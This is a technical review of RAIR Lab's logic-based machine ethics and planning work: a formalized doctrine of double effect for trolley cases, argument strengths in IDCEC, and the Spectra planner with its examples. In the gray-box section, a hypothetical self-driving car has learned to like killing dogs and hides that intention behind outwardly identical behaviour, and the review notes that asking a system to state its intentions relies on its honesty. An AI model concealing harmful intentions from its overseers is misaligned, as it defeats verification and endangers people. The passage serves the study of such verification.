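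F3a depends on the same reading, because prevented deaths are the only good effects in the example. It also has a note that F2 should still hold after removing all good effects except the intended one. If "the intended one" meant a single effect, saving P1 would only balance the death of P3, and flipping the switch would fail this test. The note makes sense if the phrase covers every good effect the agent intends, which here means saving both people.

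F4 gives different results for the two actions. Deleting every formula that mentions P3 from the switching scenario leaves the trolley on the side track and the two people alive. In the pushing scenario, the same deletion removes the push, so the trolley runs on and kills them. P3's death is therefore a means only in the pushing scenario. The formula with the subtraction as printed could not give this result, because it would keep only the formulae about P3, and without the trolley or its laws of motion nothing would imply that P1 dies.

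| Scenario | Formulae in Γ | Simulation without the action | Simulation with the action | Checking F4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | 39 | 0.591 s | 1.116 s | 0.49 s (holds) |
| Push | 38 | 0.602 s | 0.801 s | 0.055 s (fails) |

ShadowProver took another 0.57 seconds to verify F1, F3a and F3b for both scenarios together, bringing the total to about 4.2 seconds. It makes sense that the F4 check failed quickly, since a single harmful means violates the condition, whereas passing requires checking every pair of effects. Two problems with about 40 formulae each don't show how the times would grow in a busier setting.

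People supplied the utilities, the threshold, any prohibitions, the physics of the trolley and the premise that the agent ought to save both P1 and P2. From these, the prover derived where the trolley goes, who dies, what the agent intends and whether the death is a means. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord would have preferred the agent to derive its duty to save P1 and P2 from more basic premises, but they point out that experimenters also tell human subjects to save the two people.

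DCEC's schema R₁₄ makes the agent intend to save the two people because it knows the situation and believes it has the duty. Nothing in Γ could make it intend P3's death, so F3b is satisfied automatically. A person who decides to push P3 surely intends the trolley to hit him, but the calculus has no schema by which an agent that intends an end also intends the means. Only F4 therefore rules out the push. This is a problem for the paper's claim to cover Frances Kamm's doctrine of triple effect, which permits harm as a means if the agent doesn't intend it. The natural way to get that doctrine is to drop F4, but the model would then permit the push too.

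The verdict is also not part of the agent's own reasoning. The definition refers to what can be proved from Γ, which DCEC cannot express, so no DCEC formula can express that one agent knows that another's action complies with the doctrine. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord left this to an extended dialect.

### The gray box requirement

The conditions can be used to check an existing AI system as well as to design a new one. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord illustrate why such a check must consider intentions with two self-driving cars that have the same utilities and available actions. Each must hit either a person or a dog, and each hits the dog. One car has learned to like killing dogs and intends to do it whenever it can. Only that car's action violates the doctrine, although an observer would see no difference between the two.

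A black box, which only takes in observations and puts out actions, therefore can't be verified. One could ask the system to state its intentions, but then the check would rely on its honesty. Intentions can't be read directly from a utility function either. Winning a million dollars has high utility for most people, yet few intend to win it, because they know it is out of reach. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord ask for at least a "gray box" that reveals what the system intends and what it is forbidden to do. They say the underlying system can have any architecture, including a deep neural network, as long as it exposes this information. That condition is hard for a neural network to meet, because its intentions, if it has any, are not explicitly labeled.

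They sketch how two common kinds of system might qualify. STRIPS-style planners, which describe each action by its preconditions and the facts it adds and deletes, are the easier case because people give them explicit goals, which can stand in for intentions. One effect would count as a means to another if it is a precondition of one action in the plan and a later action adds the other effect. This definition leaves out the most direct kind of means. If a robot steals a key and then opens a door with it, having the key is a precondition of opening the door, not of an earlier action. The definition also counts unrelated steps as means if they come in the right order.

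The other sketch concerns partially observable Markov decision processes, in which an agent that can't fully see its surroundings acts to maximize a reward. Here a designer would have to break each state into separate variables to distinguish good effects from bad ones, and then add goal states to represent intentions.

### Rival programs and later extensions

Other groups had already implemented the doctrine in software. Fiona Berreby, Gauvain Bourgne and Jean-Gabriel Ganascia (2015) and Luís Moniz Pereira and Ari Saptawijaya (2016) both used logic programming, in which a program is a set of facts and rules and the computer runs it by drawing inferences from them. Pereira and Saptawijaya use counterfactuals to tell means from side effects, while Berreby and colleagues deliberately avoid them. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord praise the first approach but say it is not expressive enough, because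 it works with whole propositions and cannot quantify over agents or utilities. They also object that both systems are extensional, which can lead to contradictions like the one about the owner of the knife when a program has to represent knowledge or intention.

The objection applies to a general-purpose moral reasoner but not to the trolley problems. These involve three people, one trolley and a finite number of steps, so a program can write out every quantified statement case by case. The knife contradiction also arises only if one person has two names. The simpler definition of ⊗ assumes that nothing has two names, though a second version drops that assumption. So the comparison doesn't show that the rival programs would get either scenario wrong.

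The lab then extended the doctrine to self-sacrifice. If the agent jumps in front of the trolley instead of pushing P3, F4 still forbids it, since the agent's own death is a means to saving the others. The extended version, which Govindarajulu and colleagues summarize, permits the jump because it makes an exception for harm that the agent knows will fall only on itself. The exception doesn't apply to a parent whose death leaves grieving children, if their grief counts as a bad effect. The extension also bases the first two conditions on the agent's beliefs. The agent must believe that the action is not forbidden and that the benefit is large enough. This is a reasonable standard for blame, but as a safety check it would permit a disastrous action by a badly misinformed agent.

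Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *Counterfactual Conditionals in Quantified Modal Logic*, returned to the missing fifth condition and split it in two. The agent must desire that the situation were different, and it must believe that it would not perform the action in a different situation. They reject the usual analysis of such conditionals, which looks at the possible world most similar to ours in which the "if" part is true. They also criticize the main alternative, which asks whether the "then" part follows from the "if" part plus whatever laws are compatible with it, because many accounts of "compatible" seem circular. They implemented their own system and used it to model double effect and to generate a dataset of true and false counterfactuals. The wording of the condition still needs work. An agent facing three people on the track instead of two is in a different situation and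 would still pull the switch. The condition presumably means a situation in which nobody needs saving, but this isn't stated.

### Weighing conflicting arguments

All of this assumes that the program's information is correct. ShadowAdjudicator is meant for cases where the program has received conflicting information. In a 2021 article, Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola described an ethical version of the problem. One machine reports φ, a second reports ¬φ, and a third reports that neither should be believed but that ψ should, at some level of likelihood. An adjudicating agent must still recommend an ethically acceptable course of action to humans.

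*Argument-based inductive logics, with coverage of compromised perception* has a simpler example. Alice sees a blue cube on a table, while Bob, looking at the same table through his glasses, says that it is an orange sphere. ShadowAdjudicator handles such disputes in IDCEC, the inductive version of DCEC. Its belief operator B^σ(a, t, φ) carries a strength σ, a whole number from −5 to 5, where 0 means that the evidence is evenly balanced. Four schemata set and combine the strengths:

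- Testimony: if someone tells a that φ, then a later believes φ at strength 1.
- Perception: if a perceives φ, then a believes φ at strength 4.
- Persistence: a belief carries forward to a later time unless Γ proves that a no longer holds it at that strength.
- Weakest link: if a believes several statements at strengths from 0 to 5, and they are consistent and together prove φ, then a believes φ at the lowest of those strengths.

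When arguments conflict, the one whose conclusion has the higher strength prevails. Alice believes in the cube at strength 4 because she sees it, and in the sphere at strength 1 because Bob told her about it, so she keeps her belief in the cube. Bob keeps his belief in the sphere for the same reason. The consistency requirement prevents either of them from combining the two beliefs and deriving any statement from the contradiction. But someone who only hears the two reports believes both at strength 1, and these schemata don't break the tie without more information, such as whether Bob's glasses are tinted.

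IDCEC as printed has a more basic problem. It adds its schemata to those of DCEC, which still include R₁ and R₄, and these two together rule out misperception. If Alice perceives a cube and Bob perceives a sphere, the calculus implies that the object is both. A calculus for faulty perception has to drop R₁ or limit it to perceptions known to be accurate.

The weakest-link rule is simple, but it doesn't account for how uncertainty adds up. If twenty independent beliefs each have a 95 percent chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is only about 36 percent, yet the rule gives their conjunction the same strength as each one. These schemata also don't let evidence accumulate, so ten independent witnesses count for no more than one. Persistence can also leave conflicting beliefs in place. If Alice looks more closely and now perceives a sphere, her belief in the sphere has strength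 4, but her old belief in the cube also carries forward at strength 4 unless another schema cancels it. The paper prints only some of the schemata and refers readers to Giancola's 2023 dissertation for the rest, which may address some of these problems.

The lab accepts coarse strengths because people rarely reason with numerical probabilities and often get them wrong when they try. The Monty Hall problem, the first case study in the 2024 paper, is a famous example. A contestant picks one of three doors, and the host, who knows which door hides the prize, opens another one that doesn't. Most people consider the two closed doors equally likely and stay with their first choice, but switching wins two times in three because the first choice is right only one time in three. The lab uses the problem to argue that a machine has to supply an argument the person can check, because someone who believes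 in staying will learn little from the answer alone. The lab's solution uses probability as well as likelihood, so it doesn't show that strengths alone would be enough. The other two case studies connect the reasoners to perception, one through the lab's robot PERI.2 and the other through ARCADIA, a computer model of human attention and perception.

The paper also responds to several objections, including Trevor Bench-Capon and Paul Dunne's 2007 claim that proof demonstrates while argument only persuades. The lab replies that a machine can check its inductive arguments as well as it can check proofs, since every step must match a schema. On the same grounds, the lab rejects a principle of the argumentation framework ASPIC+ that separates strict rules, whose premises guarantee the conclusion, from defeasible ones, whose premises only create a presumption. This reply confuses whether a step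 matches a schema with whether its premises guarantee its conclusion. A machine can check that Alice's belief in the cube follows the perception schema, but what she perceived still only creates a presumption that the cube is there. IDCEC needs the distinction between strict and defeasible rules as much as ASPIC+ does, and its strengths are one way of drawing it.

The lab answers the objection that logics this expressive are undecidable by saying that it aims to solve particular problems and sets a time limit. None of the three case studies came close to that limit. This approach is sensible for a prover, but in an adjudicator it can change the verdict, because the weaker side wins if the program doesn't find the stronger side's argument in time.

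## How Spectra plans, and what the lab has demonstrated with it

Spectra works out which actions an agent should take, and in what order, by extending STRIPS, a planning method that Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson published in 1971. In the version of STRIPS that planners use today, a state is a set of simple facts such as on(A, table), and any fact missing from the set counts as false. An action can be taken when all its preconditions are in the current state, and it then adds some facts and deletes others. The planner looks for a sequence of actions that leads from the initial state to one containing every goal.

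A planner that treats missing facts as false can't represent an agent's ignorance. If the agent doesn't know whether it will rain, leaving Rain out of the state means that it won't rain. Conformant planners handle this by listing every state the agent might be in and looking for a plan that works in all of them. Spectra describes the possibilities with formulae instead. The single formula Rain ∨ Snow ∨ Sun covers three kinds of weather, and a formula with quantifiers can cover infinitely many states.

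### The planning problem and the search

Brandon Rozek and Selmer Bringsjord describe the method in the RAIR Lab paper *Spectra* (2024). A planning problem is a tuple ⟨L, A, Γ₀, G⟩, where L is a logic, A is a set of actions, and Γ₀ and G are sets of formulae of L that represent the initial state space and the goal. Each action is a tuple ⟨χ, Pre, Add, Del, C⟩ of its variables, its preconditions, the formulae it adds, the formulae it deletes, and its cost (1 unless the user sets another). Replacing the variables with terms turns a general action, such as "x moves right", into a particular one.

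A particular action is applicable when Γₜ ⊢ Pre, so the preconditions only have to be provable and need not be in the set. Taking the action produces the next state space:

Γₜ₊₁ = (Γₜ − Del) ∪ Add

The agent has reached its goal when Γₜ ⊢ G. Spectra can work with any logic whose prover can test whether a formula follows from others and find the substitutions that make it follow.

The update rule adds and deletes formulae as written, without considering what they imply. If Wet is deleted from {Rain, Rain → Wet, Wet}, it still follows from the other two formulae. Deleting A ∧ B leaves B ∧ A in place, a case that Rozek and Bringsjord hope to handle with an extra layer of quick checks. The original STRIPS also used sets of first-order formulae and a theorem prover, and Vladimir Lifschitz showed in 1987 that its updates could give wrong results unless users restricted which formulae they put in.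 Later planners mostly kept to simple facts. Spectra regains the expressive power of the original STRIPS, so its users also have to be careful about which formulae they put in.

The search uses A*, a standard algorithm that always explores the most promising option next. Spectra keeps a queue of pairs, each consisting of a state space Γ and the plan π that leads to it, and repeats these steps:

1. Take the pair with the lowest value of C(π) + h(Γ), where C(π) is the total cost of the plan so far and h(Γ) estimates the cost still to come.
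2. Ask the prover whether Γ ⊢ G. If it does, record π as a solution.
3. For each action, ask the prover which substitutions make the preconditions provable. There may be infinitely many, so Spectra needs a limit on how many the prover returns.
4. Compute the state space that each resulting action leads to, and put it in the queue unless the search has already visited it.

The loop ends when Spectra has found as many plans as the user requested or has nothing left to explore. At present h(Γ) is 0 for every state space, so nothing guides the search toward the goal, and it tries plans in order of increasing cost. This guarantees that the first plan it finds has the lowest cost, provided the prover's results are all correct. But with ten applicable actions at each step there are a million six-step sequences, and every new state space requires more calls to the prover.

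Fast classical planners often estimate the distance to the goal by ignoring deletions, which makes the problem easier to solve. This method doesn't carry over directly to Spectra. An action that makes φ true usually adds φ and deletes ¬φ, so ignoring the deletion leaves a contradiction. Every goal follows from a contradiction, so the estimated distance would be zero.

Spectra reduces the number of prover calls by storing earlier answers. In a monotonic logic, if φ follows from a set of formulae, it also follows from any superset, and if it does not follow, it does not follow from any subset. Rozek and Bringsjord use these shortcuts only when the logic is monotonic. Full DCEC is not, because it contains the event calculus. Spectra treats a prover call that runs out of time as a failure. If it stored that result as "does not follow", it would wrongly rule out subsets from which the prover could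 have found the proof quickly.

### A secret in two rooms

The paper's main example uses DCC, a fragment of DCEC without times. DCC has operators for belief, knowledge, common knowledge, perception and speech, but none for desire, intention or obligation. Omitting times makes sense here because the sequence of state spaces already represents change.

In the Grapevine problem, which Christian Muise and colleagues introduced in 2015, agents move between rooms and share secrets with whoever is present. Agents a, b and c all start in the left room, p1, and each believes only its own secret. Writing the(a) for a's secret, the goal has three parts:

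- B(b, the(a)): b believes a's secret.
- ¬B(c, the(a)): c does not believe it.
- B(a, B(b, the(a))): a believes that b believes it.

An agent can move left or right, share a secret with both of the others when all three are together, or share it with one of them when the other is elsewhere. Spectra found a two-action plan in which c moves right and then a shares its secret with b in p1. The move replaces at(c, p1) and ¬at(c, p2) with ¬at(c, p1) and at(c, p2). Agent a can now share the secret with b alone, because a and b are in p1 and c is not. Sharing it adds B(b, the(a)) and B(a, B(b, the(a))), which are the first and third parts of the goal, and deletes ¬B(b, the(a)). The second part, ¬B(c, the(a)), was in Γ₀ from the start and still holds because neither action removes it.

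No single action would be enough, because while all three agents are in the same room, a can only share the secret with both of the others, and then c learns it. The plan also depends on the initial description including ¬B(c, the(a)). Spectra doesn't treat missing facts as false, so without this formula the second part of the goal would be unprovable.

Rozek and Bringsjord asked for two plans and also got a three-action plan, in which a and b move right and leave c behind. They number this plan first. A search in order of cost should find the two-action plan first, so the numbering presumably doesn't follow the order of discovery.

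The example shows that Spectra accepts nested beliefs in goals and effects. It tests reasoning about them only lightly, because every part of the goal appears word for word in the final state space. A planner that treated each belief formula as an opaque label would find the same plan, and Muise and colleagues had already solved such problems by translating them for a classical planner. In a harder test, b could reach the goal only by drawing a conclusion from what it hears.

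### Opening a safe without knowing the combination

Planning under uncertainty makes more use of the prover. A closed safe has two possible combinations, c₁ and c₂, and exactly one is correct:

Γ₀ = {(correct(c₁) ∧ ¬correct(c₂)) ∨ (¬correct(c₁) ∧ correct(c₂))}

The action try(c) has the effect of adding correct(c) → open. If correct(c) were a precondition instead, the agent could never act, because Γ₀ proves neither correct(c₁) nor correct(c₂). After both attempts, the state space contains Γ₀, correct(c₁) → open and correct(c₂) → open. One of the two combinations must be correct, so open follows. It doesn't follow after only one attempt, because the other combination might be the right one.

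Rozek and Bringsjord see an advantage here over planners that list every possible state. With n unknown facts, such a list can have 2ⁿ entries, while Spectra can leave the unknown facts out. This saves memory, but the prover may still have to go through the same cases when it looks for a proof, and the paper gives no timings to show how much work that takes.

The conditionals also stay in the state space after the safe is open. Suppose the agent then closes it with an action that deletes open and adds ¬open. The two conditionals still imply that the safe is open, so the state space is contradictory. Whoever writes the closing action has to know which attempts the agent might have made and have the action delete those conditionals too.

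### The toggled locker

A button that reverses an unknown condition is harder to describe. An agent faces three lockers, A, B and C. It knows that B is locked and that exactly one of A and C is locked, but not which. Pressing the button unlocks A if it is locked and locks it if it isn't. Writing this effect as locked(A) → ¬locked(A) and ¬locked(A) → locked(A) produces a contradiction, because the formulae don't distinguish the state before the press from the state after it.

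Rozek and Bringsjord propose switching to IDCEC, the lab's inductive calculus, where beliefs have times. The button then has two rules:

- B(a, t, locked(A)) → B(a, t+1, ¬locked(A))
- B(a, t, ¬locked(A)) → B(a, t+1, locked(A))

The paper states that the agent ends up with an appropriately noncommittal belief. But the belief it prints has C locked in both cases, even though C was unlocked in one of the two original possibilities and the button doesn't affect it.

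Their rules don't yield the printed belief or the correct one. The agent believes a disjunction, which is different from believing that A is locked or believing that A is unlocked. Neither rule's condition is met, so neither rule applies. Meanwhile, the persistence schema in *Argument-based inductive logics* carries the agent's original belief about the lockers forward, because nothing here proves that the agent has dropped it:

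| Before the button | Correct result | Result as printed | Result of the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| A locked, C unlocked | both unlocked | A unlocked, C locked | A locked, C unlocked |
| A unlocked, C locked | both locked | both locked | A unlocked, C locked |

After the button is pressed, A and C are either both locked or both unlocked. The agent still falsely believes that exactly one of them is locked.

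Attaching times to the lockers as well as to the beliefs would solve the problem. The button's effect becomes "A is locked at time 1 if and only if it was not locked at time 0", and B and C stay as they were. Reasoning by cases inside the agent's belief then gives the correct disjunction, and the rule for the button itself needs no defeasible logic. But the formalization must also state what the button leaves unchanged, which STRIPS avoids and the event calculus handles with its persistence axiom.

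### When the description or the prover fails

Every formula can be proved from a contradictory state space, so Spectra would report that the agent had reached its goal, whatever the goal was. In Grapevine, forgetting to delete ¬B(b, the(a)) when b learns the secret would create such a contradiction. The search makes these mistakes worse because it favors a short plan that leads to a contradiction over a longer one that works. Users must therefore keep the initial description and every reachable state space consistent, and no program can check this in general for a logic as strong as first-order logic.

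Undecidability also makes the planner incomplete. If the prover runs out of time on a precondition, Spectra drops an available action, and if it runs out of time on the goal, Spectra misses a working plan. Rozek and Bringsjord defend the time limits with Herbert Simon's idea of satisficing, accepting a good enough result instead of seeking the best one. That is a reasonable way to run a planner, but users need to know how often it fails. The 2024 paper reports no benchmark, success rate or running time, even for its own examples.

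### The room that corrects a false belief

The lab did report a time for an earlier demonstration. In *Toward Cognitive and Immersive Systems* (2017), Peveler, Govindarajulu and colleagues describe a room they built with IBM researchers to help groups work together. Microphones pick up speech, IBM's Watson Assistant extracts what the speaker wants, and three projectors display the results. The room also tracks what each person in it believes.

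Its test involved two people and three blocks, A, B and C, which all start on a table. One person puts A on B. The other sets the goal of getting C onto B and leaves. While he is away, his partner moves A back to the table, changes the goal to having A on C, and puts A there. He returns and tries to take A off C. This makes sense to him, because he can't move C with a block on top of it, but it would undo the finished task.

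Peveler and colleagues first tested the room on a version of the false-belief task with blocks. Just after A went back to the table, they asked where the room and each person believed A was. ShadowProver derived that the room and the person present believed it was on the table, and that the absent person believed it was still on B. In the second test, the absent person returned and reached for A, and the room showed him the current goal next to the one he had in mind, with a plan for each. This response took about 748 milliseconds on average, including network delays, and called both ShadowProver and Spectra several times. The test used three blocks and one scripted sequence, so the figure shows that the system was fast enough for conversation on a small problem. Peveler and colleagues write that the work scales well to larger numbers of blocks, but they give no measurements.

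They also derive "expectation of usefulness", the property that if one person sees an event and sees that someone else is out of range, the first person believes that the room will inform the other. They establish that the absent person did not perceive the event and infer from this that the person does not believe it happened. But someone who missed an event may have heard about it by phone, so the argument needs an extra premise that people in this setting learn of events only by perceiving them.

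The rules behind the property are also very strong. The room perceives everything that happens, and whenever it believes that a person lacks one of its beliefs, it shares that belief with them. If it followed these rules literally, it would flood everyone with information, and it would ruin the Grapevine plan by telling c the secret. The room does no ethical reasoning about what to pass on. The rules state that it does inform people, not that it ought to, and Peveler and colleagues note that they did not use the deontic part of DCEC.

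### Nesting cups and a robot with a puzzle

Govindarajulu's first version of Spectra used SNARK and, for some applications, ShadowProver. His original project page shows it applied to a seriated cup challenge, where the task is to nest cups in order of size. Searching through every possible move is slow, so the user can supply a method, a reusable recipe for a common situation. For example, if cup b is inside a larger cup d and an empty cup c is between them in size, the method is to take b out of d, put b in c, and put c in d. The planner verifies that the method works for the given cups before it returns the plan. Procedural attachment is faster but loses this check, because it lets special-purpose code bypass formal reasoning. The method's conditions concern only size and containment, not beliefs or obligations, so a first-order prover is enough.

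PERI.2 is a robot that carries out Spectra's plans. It has an industrial arm, a three-fingered hand with touch sensors, and three cameras that recognize images. According to RAIR Lab's *Cognitive Robotics* page, its software connects Spectra to the Robot Operating System, a widely used framework for controlling robots. The system translates what the cameras detect into formulae and each step of a plan into a movement.

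The main task for the robot PERI.2 is Meta-Forms, a puzzle in which the player uses visual clues to place nine pieces on a three-by-three board. One clue limited the blue square to position 1, 2, 4 or 5. Three of these positions already held pieces, so ShadowProver proved that the square belonged in position 4, and the robot put it there. When the researchers filled the room with artificial fog that hid some of the clues, ShadowProver could no longer rule out enough positions. Without a proof to act on, the robot didn't guess, and the puzzle went unsolved. *Argument-based inductive logics* reports that no reasoning or planning run in its case studies took more than three seconds on a laptop.

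The lab also hoped that PERI.2 would cope with fog by looking from several angles, and that it would fit a splint to an artificial arm. Slowik (2025), in *Hybrid cognitive robotics+ & explorations therein with the robot peri.2*, reports that the robot solved physical logic puzzles and a social deduction challenge, but lists the fog task, the splinting task and making sculptures from literary prompts as unmet. The robot combines logic with machine learning because complicated visual scenes are difficult to interpret with logic alone. Its puzzle work involves knowledge and intention, but the published accounts describe no obligation or ethical constraint on its plans.

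RAIR Lab's *Automated Cognitive Planning and Plan Recognition* page lists obligation among the operators available to Spectra and describes it as necessary for agents to deal with ethical situations. A user could require that an action be permitted by adding "the agent is not obliged to refrain from this" to its preconditions. Spectra takes an action only after proving its preconditions, so this would be the strict version of condition F1. The doctrine of double effect as a whole couldn't be written as a precondition, because DCEC can't express its verdict. A separate program would have to check each proposed plan against the doctrine.

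### The code and Rozek's later work

Spectra is a public Java program that comes with example problem files and a script for running them. The RAIR Lab warns in its instructions that Spectra will not compile on Java 8, the version ShadowProver requires. Building each program with a Java version that suits it may not remove the conflict, because Spectra uses ShadowProver as a library and the two would normally run together on Java 17.

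Rozek has since taken a different approach to uncertainty. *Towards automated planning and goal recognition under qualitative uncertainty*, his dissertation, deals with agents that can judge which possibilities are more likely than others but can't give probabilities. He defended it in March 2026 with Bringsjord as his adviser, according to RPI's *Computer Science Thesis Defense* (2026) notice. Its framework, QUGAF, assigns levels of belief to individual facts and translates the problem into classical STRIPS. The levels build on the lab's work on cognitive likelihood, which is also the source of the strengths in IDCEC.

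In another part of the dissertation, Rozek ranks initial states and the effects of actions by how surprising they would be. Suppose a robot expects a key to be in a drawer, would be surprised to find it in a coat, and would be astonished if it were lost. Searching the drawer and then the coat fails only if the key is lost, so this plan has a higher degree of what the theory calls necessity than searching only the drawer, which also fails if the key is in the coat. Rozek's algorithm first plans for the most likely scenario, then looks for a scenario in which the plan fails and uses it to improve the next attempt. He proves that this leads to a plan with the highest possible necessity, and in his experiments it outperformed a simpler method that repeatedly searches for a plan meeting a given threshold.

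The same idea helps an observer work out what another agent is trying to do. The observer rules out any goal for which the agent's actions so far could not belong to a plan of the highest necessity. This assumes that the agent never settles for a less reliable plan, so the method is risky with careless or hurried people. The conference paper *Filtering Goals of Necessity-Optimal Agents in Qualitative Possibilistic Recognition via Planning* (Rozek and Bringsjord, 2026) is about this kind of goal recognition.

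The dissertation does not appear to build on Spectra. Its abstract doesn't mention the planner, DCEC or ShadowProver, and translating uncertainty into classical STRIPS is nearly the opposite of Spectra's method, which keeps the richer formulae and sends them to a prover. The lab had planned to build goal recognition on Spectra, but Rozek's version turns recognition into a planning problem about degrees of surprise. His RPI profile lists automated planning under ethical constraints among his research interests, but the abstract describes no methods that use such constraints.
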